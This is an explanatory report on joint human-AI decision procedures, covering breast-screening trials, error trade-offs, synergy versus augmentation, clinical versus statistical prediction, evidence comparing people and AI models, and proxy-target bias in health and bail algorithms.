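# Combining the strengths of people and AI in decision-making

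## What a joint decision is and how it is judged

In joint human-AI decision-making, a person and a machine-learning system both contribute to one decision. A machine-learning system, or model, is a program that finds statistical patterns in past cases and uses them to estimate something about a new case, such as whether an X-ray shows disease or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Hospitals, schools, banks and public agencies now use such systems, and in many of them a person still has some part in the outcome. People and models often make different kinds of errors, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, so each may catch some of the errors that the other misses.

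A joint decision procedure is a fixed arrangement for how a person and an AI contribute to a decision. It settles which cases each one sees, whether either sees the other's judgement first, and which one makes the final decision. The arrangement has to be fixed because its error rate can be measured only if it runs the same way from case to case. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on some days but not others is using AI, but has no joint decision procedure.

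### Four ways to share a decision

Most procedures take one of four forms or mix them. Breast screening is a convenient example because radiologists and software judge the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and answer the same question, whether the woman should come back for further tests.

Under deferral, a rule sends some cases to the machine alone and others to a person. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a proposal from Norway in which software would score every examination and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. Using past examinations, the Norwegian researchers estimated that this would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

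A programme can collect a human and an AI judgement on every case, instead of dividing the cases between them, and merge the two by a rule. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested such a rule on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and software scored it without the radiologists seeing the result. If any of the three flagged the scan, it went to a consensus meeting, where doctors decided whether to recall the woman. A stricter rule would require two flags. Under either rule, each party commits to a judgement before learning the other's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds that this kind of merging seems to depend on the two parties' errors being uncorrelated.

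Advice is far more common, at least in experiments. The person sees the machine's output and then makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments on people working with AI, and more than 95% of the systems in them worked this way. For example, a radiologist opens a scan on which software has already marked the suspicious regions. The radiologist must then tell good marks from bad ones, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) identifies this step as the weak point of the form. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice despite one's own contrary judgement or other evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice where one would accept the same advice from a person.

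The machine can also decide while a person keeps a veto. In screening, software would issue the all-clear unless a radiologist stopped it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) outlines a similar arrangement for British hospitals, in which software would report normal chest films by itself and the treating clinician could ask for a radiologist's review. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a pilot in Singapore that gives doctors a smaller veto. Software there sets which films a radiologist reports first, and the doctor can overrule that order, but a radiologist still reports every film. In lending, Directive (EU) 2023/2225 lets a consumer demand human intervention, including an explanation of the assessment, when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing. Germany's new credit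 law took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, a guide by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

An override occurs when a person decides to depart from the machine's recommendation, and it can happen under advice as well as under a veto. The classic reason for an override is a broken-leg case, in which the person knows a rare, decisive fact that the model does not take into account, such as that a loan applicant's employer closed that morning.

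The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify which of these forms is meant. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it covers a person who does the task in place of the AI, while a "human on the loop" reviews the AI's output, typically when the AI's confidence is low. In writing on autonomous weapons, a human in the loop must start the action and a human on the loop can only abort it. Real programmes also mix the forms. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women, software both assigned scans to one radiologist or two and advised those radiologists on what to look at (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

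### Two kinds of error and their costs

A procedure that answers yes or no can give a false positive, here the recall of a healthy woman, or a false negative, here a missed cancer. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the procedure catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it correctly clears. In MASAI, specificity was 98.5% with or without AI, or about 15 false positives per 1,000 healthy women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, so the AI-supported arm missed about 20 of every 100 cancers and the other arm missed about 26.

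Prevalence, or how common a condition is, changes what these rates mean in practice. Lehnen and colleagues counted 115 breast cancers among their 15,356 women, or 0.75%. A program that labeled every scan healthy would have been right more than 99% of the time but missed every cancer. Prevalence also affects how likely a flagged scan is to show disease. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the prevalence of disease in chest X-rays. In 1,000 films at 1% prevalence, a reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of the 10 diseased films and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so one in twelve flagged films is diseased. At 20% prevalence, the same reader flags 180 of the 200 diseased films and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so more than two in three flagged films are diseased.

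The two errors are seldom equally harmful. In the German study, adding software as a third reader led to the discovery of ten cancers that the two radiologists had missed, and it raised recalls from 689 to 838. Of the 149 extra recalls, 139 were false alarms. Leaving the doctors' time aside, the rule is worth having only if a missed cancer is more than about fourteen times as bad as a needless recall. Most people would probably say it is much worse than that. But nine of the ten cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a subtype that Lehnen and colleagues associate with lower risk, so the case for the rule is weaker than it looks.

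If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, raising the alarm is the better choice when *pk* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of disease. This gives a threshold of *p* > 1/(*k* + 1), or 5% when *k* = 19. When misses are much worse than false alarms, the threshold has to be low, which produces many false alarms. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software caught more than 99% of abnormal chest X-rays, but with specificities of only 28% to 67%. Out of 900 normal films, such software would clear between 252 and 603 and leave the rest for radiologists.

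A threshold of this kind needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the judgement is right. If a model assigns a 4% risk of cancer to each of 1,000 women, about 40 of them should have it. If 80 do, the true risk is 8%, and a programme with a 5% threshold will send all 1,000 home when it should have recalled them. People can be badly calibrated too, like a loan officer who is right only 70% of the time when "90% sure". A model can also be calibrated without being useful. One that gave every woman in the German study the same 0.75% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone decide which women to recall.

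Merging rules also trade missed cases against false alarms. Suppose a person and a machine each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and err independently. Raising the alarm when either flags a case gives 99% sensitivity and 81% specificity, while raising it only when both do gives 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, point out that requiring both flags may therefore help when the condition is rare, and accepting either one may help when it is common.

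### Three baselines

Judging a joint procedure requires measuring the accuracy of the person alone (*H*), the machine alone (*A*) and the pair (*F*). Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it (*F* > *H*), whether or not the AI alone would do better still. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than the better of its two members alone (*F* > max(*H*, *A*)). Suppose the person is right in 80% of cases, the machine in 85% and the pair in 83%. The pair achieves augmentation, because it is three points more accurate than the person, but not synergy, because it is two points less accurate than the machine. Over 1,000 cases the pair makes 170 mistakes and the machine 150, so an organisation that was free to let the machine decide alone would make 20 fewer mistakes by doing so.

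The pair loses the two points in cases where the person and the machine disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 29 cases out of 100, and the machine is right in 17 of those. A pair that scores 83% and keeps every answer on which the two agree has settled 15 of the 29 correctly, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Assuming independence is generous, since a person and a machine often work from the same evidence. Information overlap is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), more overlap beyond a certain point narrows the range of machine ability within which synergy is possible.

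A person who copied the machine every time would score 85%, showing more augmentation than the pair did, so augmentation alone is not evidence that the person contributed anything.

Both patterns occur in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design and interface for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair | Result |
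|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 85% | 83% | Augmentation only |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Augmentation and synergy |

The average experiment finds augmentation without synergy, and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) recently confirmed this for generative AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in that analysis came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot test for synergy. MASAI has the same gap, because it compared AI-supported reading with two unaided radiologists and had no software-only group. Its higher sensitivity shows augmentation, but not whether there was synergy. The missing baseline can matter a good deal. In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening trial, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists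 did, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. A machine-alone baseline makes no sense in some settings, such as when the outcome is how much a person learns. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, advises describing improvements in such settings only as augmentation.

A badly chosen measure can also make synergy appear where there may be none. In the German study, the average radiologist caught 76.5% of the cancers, the software 88.7%, and one radiologist plus the software 96.5%. The pair's higher rate doesn't establish synergy, because under a rule that accepts either party's flag, the pair can hardly catch fewer cancers than its better member, and even a reader who flagged scans at random would add a few. The pair also made more recalls, 704 compared with 494 for the radiologist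 and 424 for the software. A fair test has to combine missed cancers and false alarms in one score, weighted by the harm each does. The three percentages are, if anything, too high, because the study could not count cancers that every reader missed.

All of this requires knowing the right answers, which may come late or never. Learning the right answer after a decision is called outcome feedback. A bank gets it for the loans it grants but not for those it refuses. Synergy, as Ferrario and colleagues stress, is a finding about past cases, so a decision-maker cannot use it to determine whom to believe in the current case.

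### When augmentation is enough

Whether 83% is good enough depends on whether the machine could be used alone. Legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule that out. British rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report on an X-ray, so autonomous reporting is currently illegal there. The public may also object. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. A British hospital can therefore choose only between radiologists with software and radiologists without it, and the 83% accuracy with software is better than the 80% without. The hospital would still benefit from recording the software's accuracy on its own, to see how much accuracy is lost by having a human sign the report.

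Sometimes, however, the machine could acceptably decide alone, and the only reason to involve a person is to get more answers right. Then only synergy justifies the person's time, and a small gain may not be enough. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should weigh the size of the gain against the effort it takes. One extra point of accuracy is not worth a specialist's full attention on every case.

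Accuracy is not the only standard, though. If a person is right 55% of the time, a machine 56% and the pair 58%, the pair has achieved synergy but is still wrong in 42 cases out of 100. Speed and cost can justify a procedure that adds no accuracy. MASAI cut the reading workload by 44.2%, and in Britain an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Fairness can count against a procedure that looks good on average. Suppose a pair raises accuracy from 85% to 88% for 900 people and lowers it from 85% to 70% for the other 100. Overall accuracy rises to 86.2%, even though the smaller group is much worse off. Accuracy also depends on what the model predicts, which is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. For example, a lending model may predict missed payments instead of whether a loan would harm the borrower.

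A joint decision is also judged on answerability, meaning that someone can give reasons for the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Nash and colleagues find no established framework for who answers for an AI system's errors. A person in the procedure can fill that gap only if they have the time, information and authority to change the result. A loan officer who has to sign 300 machine-made refusals in an hour provides nominal review, which is human approval on paper with no power to catch errors.

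## What people and machines each bring to a decision

When the aim is accuracy, a person should be part of a joint decision procedure only if they add something the machine lacks. Attempts to identify what people might add go back at least to 1951, when a report on the design of air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, included a list of eleven statements comparing humans and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it. According to the list, humans are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, performing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly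 and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once.

Fitts and his colleagues warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", a caution that is lost if designers read the list literally, automating everything in the machines' half and leaving the rest to people. The list put inductive reasoning, which means drawing a general rule from examples, on the human side, but this is exactly what machine-learning systems do. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries about the eleven statements. Respondents favoured machines on detection, perception and long-term memory, where Fitts had favoured humans. Because the survey measured opinion, it shows only how far beliefs had changed.

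Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to any list of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", the phrases that MABA-MABA stands for. They reject the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses", because automation changes the work people do and forces them to adapt their skills. For example, a radiologist who reads only the scans that software has flagged sees many more cancers per hundred scans than before and gets less practice with ordinary scans. Tests of radiologists done before the change may be a poor guide to how they perform after it.

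The objection is sound, but whoever designs a procedure still has to decide who does what. De Winter and Dodou defend the list because it captured the main pattern of automation, which is that tasks go to machines once machines do them better. A list of strengths can still be useful if each entry states when and under what conditions the strength was tested.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

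In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula better predicts how a person will turn out when both have the same facts, such as test scores, life history and an interviewer's ratings. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl call the clinician's method clinical, because it relies on informal thought and sometimes on discussion with colleagues, and the formula's method mechanical. About 20 comparisons of the two existed when Meehl wrote his book. Four decades later there were 136, and in almost all of them the mechanical method was as good or better.

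*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues that statistically pooled many studies, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on how the analysis was run, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, the two were about equally accurate. In a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the clinicians' share even lower, at most 5% of the studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods more accurate, but only somewhat. The formula's advantage is therefore real but fairly modest, though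 even a formula that only ties with a clinician is attractive because it costs almost nothing to run.

Recht (2025) argues that statistical rules win these contests "almost by definition", because the contests have few possible outcomes, use machine-readable data, and are scored by the average over many cases. Suppose 70 of 100 loan applicants with identical records will repay. A rule that predicts repayment for all of them is right 70 times. A loan officer who tries to pick out the 30 defaulters by intuition, using only those records, can expect to be right about 58 times: 49 among the repayers and 9 among the defaulters. To beat the rule, the officer has to know something that isn't in the records.

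The formula also depends on people, because some of its inputs, such as an interviewer's ratings, are human judgements. Researchers who have reviewed these studies conclude that people collect information well but are worse at combining it. One sensible division of labour would therefore have people observe and rate, and a formula weigh the information.

### Differences at each step of a decision

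In Meehl's contest, people and models have the same task and the same facts. Outside that contest, they differ at every step. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) sorts these differences into four parts: task definition, input, internal processing and output. The taxonomy covers decisions that depend on a prediction, such as whether a borrower will default.

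People and models may differ in task definition, meaning that they have different aims for the same decision. A model usually minimises its average error on one measure. A banker also cares about keeping the client and about the bank's own lending practices, which are hard to capture fully in a formula. The model's measure may also be a poor proxy for the real goal. One hospital tool, for example, predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it.

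The first difference in input is that people can use information that was never recorded. A doctor sees how a patient looks and a judge talks to a defendant, and much of what they notice never reaches a database. This information may mislead them as well as inform them, so it is only a potential advantage. The second difference is in past experience. A credit model can learn from millions of loans, far more than any person could, but its data on each loan are limited to the same few recorded fields. A loan officer learns from their own loans and those of a few colleagues, but also from life outside the bank, such as watching a family cope with the loss of an income.

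In internal processing, people can draw on their understanding of causes. A loan officer who learns that a town's main factory will close can work out that the town's restaurants will struggle too, even if she has never seen a factory close. A model that has learned only from payment histories would need examples of closures, probably many of them. But people sometimes see causes where there are none. An officer who has seen three restaurant loans fail may decide that restaurants are bad borrowers, when a model trained on 30,000 such loans would find nothing unusual about them. People are also less sensitive to small numerical differences. Debts of 31% and 34% of income look much the same to an officer reading a file, while a model can weigh the difference properly. Rastogi and colleagues add that people often use rules of thumb, which may do better than a complex model when the outcome is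 very uncertain.

People often have a wider range of actions available than models do. A model that screens reports of child maltreatment may only be able to recommend for or against an investigation, whereas a human screener can phone someone to find out more. People are also less consistent. Studies have found that doctors, psychologists and managers sometimes judge the same case differently on two occasions, and the reason can be as irrelevant as the time of day. A standard model gives the same output for the same case every time, and much faster. People are generally better at explaining a decision to other people, but their explanations may not match how they really decided. A model's computation can be traced exactly, but a long list of multiplications is of little use to someone who wants to know why they were refused a loan. Neither people nor models give reliable estimates of their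 own confidence.

Since 2022, language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in writing, have made some of these differences between people and machines less clear. They can ask for missing information and write fluent explanations, though these too may not match how the model reached its answer. They are also less consistent than an ordinary scoring model because they usually choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently each time.

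How much a person and a machine can gain from working together depends on how they differ. Rastogi and colleagues simulated two parties who each predicted a number from some of ten features. When the two saw mostly different features, the best combination tended to draw on both predictions in each case. When they saw mostly the same features, it tended to use only the better prediction in each case. These results assume the best possible combination, so a real procedure would gain less.

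### Human strengths against recent evidence

Judgement was on the human side of Fitts's list, and medical diagnosis is a good test of whether it belongs there. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with o1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The most realistic of its six experiments used 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The blinding worked, since one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time when asked to guess the source, and the other 94%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to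 it.

| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available, and was no longer statistically significant by the time patients were admitted. This is surprising if people are especially good at working with little information. The scores are somewhat noisy, since the two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time, and two physicians are a small sample.

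The other experiments had similar results, with some exceptions. On 20 teaching cases, an early version called o1-preview got full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 attempts, while attending physicians did so in 28 of 80. Brodeur and colleagues also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider because missing them does the most harm. The model listed a median of 92% of these, which was not significantly more than the physicians did. This comparison used only 18 answers from the model and 18 from attending physicians, so there could easily be a real difference in either direction that it was too small to detect.

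The largest gap came from five cases about what to do next for a patient, where o1-preview scored a median of 89% and physicians with their usual resources scored 34%. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". This caution seems right, because a marking scheme that gives points for each relevant item favours long lists, which a model can easily produce.

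The paper also compares the consistency of clinicians and models. In one experiment, the models estimated the probability of disease in five primary-care cases that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already judged. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the models'. Part of that variation is disagreement between people rather than inconsistency within one person, but a patient who might see any of the 553 could be affected by both.

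The study's main limit is that it used only text. A doctor at the bedside can hear how distressed a patient is and look at a scan, but the two physicians in the emergency experiment, like the model, had only a written record made by someone else who had seen the patient. The experiment shows that a model can reason from clinical notes at least as well as a doctor can. It didn't test which would do better with the patient in the room, and Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in real care to find out. They also point out that emergency doctors often decide on immediate treatment or where to send a patient, and less often on an exact diagnosis.

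Until recently, people seemed more likely to keep an advantage over AI on long tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on research-engineering tasks in which the best AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

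That comparison is already old, and newer results show how quickly such a lead can shrink. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model passed on 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%. Anyone who divided up work in late 2025 on the assumption that agents fail at nearly all such projects would have needed to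 redo that division a year later.

The best agent still fails on almost 59% of the projects. That may overstate the human lead, because agents were compared with work that a professional had already completed successfully, and nobody tested how often a second freelancer would match it. But the results may also understate the lead, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with people. They also put all the necessary information in every brief, whereas ordinary work includes finding out what the client wants.

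A good decision-maker also has to recognise when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of factual questions that takes points off for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. When a model fails to get a question right, it has either answered wrongly, answered in part or declined to answer. Its guessing rate, which the testers call the hallucination rate, is the share of these questions that it answered wrongly. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, which two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share.

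The model with the best overall score, Claude Fable 5.2, behaves very differently. At its highest setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answers about 12% wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. This 57% is its guessing rate, and it shows that the most knowledgeable model is poor at declining questions it can't answer correctly. Net scores have still risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and the testers have since removed questions that had become too easy.

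Margondai and colleagues count this kind of self-knowledge as a human strength, but their evidence comes from studies of older models. A guessing rate of 4% is hard to reconcile with any general claim that models can't detect gaps in their knowledge. People can be badly calibrated too, and the AA-Omniscience test has no human group for comparison. The guessing rate varies more than tenfold between leading models, so designers should check it before adopting any rule under which the machine hands over cases it cannot handle.

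Margondai and colleagues also claim that people are good at handling unfamiliar problems. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be new to anyone who attempts them, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, while leading models scored under 5% when it appeared in 2025. But such leads have tended not to last. On an older test called GAIA, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15% in 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since. The 2025 puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A better reason to expect people to help with unusual cases is that the record often omits what makes a case unusual, as in a broken-leg case, and better reasoning can't make up for a fact the model was never given.

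People still learn from far less material than AI does. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. This advantage matters most when evidence is scarce, as with a new disease or a new kind of fraud, and less for tasks like reading mammograms, where millions of examples exist.

People seem to have a larger lead in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, so tasks like feeling a patient's abdomen or searching a damaged building will probably need a person for now. AI is clearly improving here too, at least in simulation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on one test of simulated robot control and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%.

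### Skill, access and standing

Most of this evidence concerns skill, meaning how well someone decides with a given set of information. A person may also have access to information that the machine lacks, and may have standing, which is the right to set the goals of a decision and the duty to answer for it. A doctor at a bedside has all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but they disappear for different reasons.

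Researchers can test for skill by giving a person and a machine the same information and comparing the results, as in Meehl's contests and the emergency-room experiment. People can lose an advantage in skill because models improve or because they themselves get worse at work they no longer practise. A human role that rests on skill alone therefore needs a new test with every major new model. The jump from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of one product suggests that an annual review may be too infrequent.

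We can test whether a person's advantage comes from access to information by giving the machine the missing fact and checking whether the person still adds anything. If a triage nurse notices that a patient's skin has turned grey and types this into the record, a language model can use it as well as a doctor can. A camera might detect the change without the nurse. Similarly, a bank that buys a daily list of company closures removes part of its loan officers' advantage. The machine can also have better access, as when it reads ten years of transactions that no officer has time to open.

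People need time and contact to learn things that a model doesn't know, and a procedure can accidentally prevent this. A loan officer who never meets or phones an applicant sees only what the model sees, perhaps less, and so has no informational advantage over it. If a bank keeps officers in the procedure because they know things the model doesn't, it has to pay for the phone calls and have a way for what officers learn to affect the outcome.

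The right to make a decision does not depend on accuracy. No number of mammograms can settle how many needless recalls are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. A model might predict quite accurately what most women would choose, which would be useful, but that would not give the software the right to choose for them. It is also unclear whether that right belongs to the radiologist, the patient or the public body that runs the programme. Similarly, the law can make a person or an organisation answerable for a decision however well the software performs.

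People with standing do not have to judge every case. Those who run a screening programme can set its threshold once, publish their reasons, hear complaints and answer for the results, while software reads many of the scans. It is worse to have a person approve each decision when they have no more skill than the machine and no information of their own, because their review is likely to be nominal. The claim that a human must be responsible is separate from the claim that a human will catch the errors, and counting errors can test only the second.

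| Strength | Who has it | Evidence | Likely durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing recorded facts | Machines | Grove and colleagues: about 10% more accurate on average | High where outcomes are few and the record is complete |
| Consistency | Machines | Brodeur and colleagues: estimates from 553 clinicians varied much more than the models' | High for scoring models, lower for language models |
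| Diagnosis from written notes | Machines, on current evidence | Brodeur and colleagues: 67.1% at triage, against 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians | High, since newer models have replaced the one tested |
| Long projects with a complete brief | People (skill) | Mazeika and colleagues and Anthropic: best agent rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | Low |
| Knowing when one lacks the answer | Unclear (skill) | Artificial Analysis: guessing rates from 4% to about 57%, with no human comparison | Depends on the model |
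| Learning from few cases | People (skill) | Margondai and colleagues: models train on at least a thousand times as many words as a child meets | Uncertain |
| Physical work | People (skill) | Margondai and colleagues: robots succeed at 12% of household tasks | Moderate, with fast progress in simulation |
| Knowing unrecorded facts | People (access) | Rastogi and colleagues: examples from medicine, courts and child protection | Lasts until someone records the fact |
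| Setting goals and answering for results | People (standing) | Rests on law and legitimacy, so accuracy tests do not bear on it | Lasts as long as laws and institutions keep it with people |

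## Settling the goal and what the model should predict

Someone with the authority to set a decision's goal has to do so before anyone can tell whether a person or a machine decides well. Deciding requires more than a prediction of what will happen, because it also depends on which outcomes matter and how serious each kind of error is.

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a group of loan applicants a 30% risk of default. A commercial bank earns €200 on each repaid loan and loses €1,000 on each default. If it lends to 100 of these applicants, it gains €14,000 from the 70 who repay and loses €30,000 on the other 30, so it should refuse them. A public fund for new businesses loses the same amount on each default but values each repaid loan at €600, because it counts the jobs the business creates. If it makes 100 of these loans, it gains €42,000 in benefits and loses €30,000, so it should lend.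 The bank should refuse anyone whose risk is above about 17%, and the fund anyone above 37.5%. A better model would move some applicants out of the range between those two figures, but the lenders would still disagree about everyone left in it.

A risk estimate also doesn't show whether acting will help. Suppose a hospital can offer a nurse's support to only one of two groups of patients. Support lowers the risk of an emergency admission from 60% to 55% in the first group and from 30% to 10% in the second. If the hospital ranks patients by risk, it will support the first group and prevent 5 admissions per 100 patients instead of 20. The hospital needs to predict how much the support will lower each group's risk. This is harder than predicting the risk itself because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without support.

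### When the model predicts a proxy

Many American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the software's risk score and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

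The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs. Databases don't record need directly, so the developer trained the model to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, which insurers do record. This seems a reasonable substitute because sicker people generally cost more. The model also predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, subsequent spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

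Black patients received less care than White patients for the same level of illness. With the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because less was spent on Black patients, an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were, even though the model did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile of predicted spending, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

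To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

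| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model picked out a small group of patients with far more than their share of both costs and illness, so any of the models might have passed an ordinary accuracy check. But the share of Black patients in that group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

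The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and required no new statistical method.

The new target is still a proxy. A condition normally enters the record only once a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. That assumption may be false, as in the example of the nurse.

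### When people have aims that the model leaves out

A model can predict something that matters and still serve only one of several aims. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on New York City cases to predict whether a defendant, if released, would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider. In one simulation, following the model's risk ranking instead of the judges' decisions reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail. It could instead reduce the number of defendants jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates.

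These gains are hard to verify because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 who came to court with relatives and detains the 40 who came alone. If 12 of the 60 later miss a court date, a model that uses only the records will estimate a 20% risk for everyone, although the risk might be 40% for those who came alone. If it is, a simulation that releases some of those 40 will predict fewer missed court dates than the city would actually see.

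This gap in the data can make a group that judges treat harshly look safer than it is. If judges release members of that group only when they seem unusually reliable, the released members will mostly turn up in court, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk for the rest of the group.

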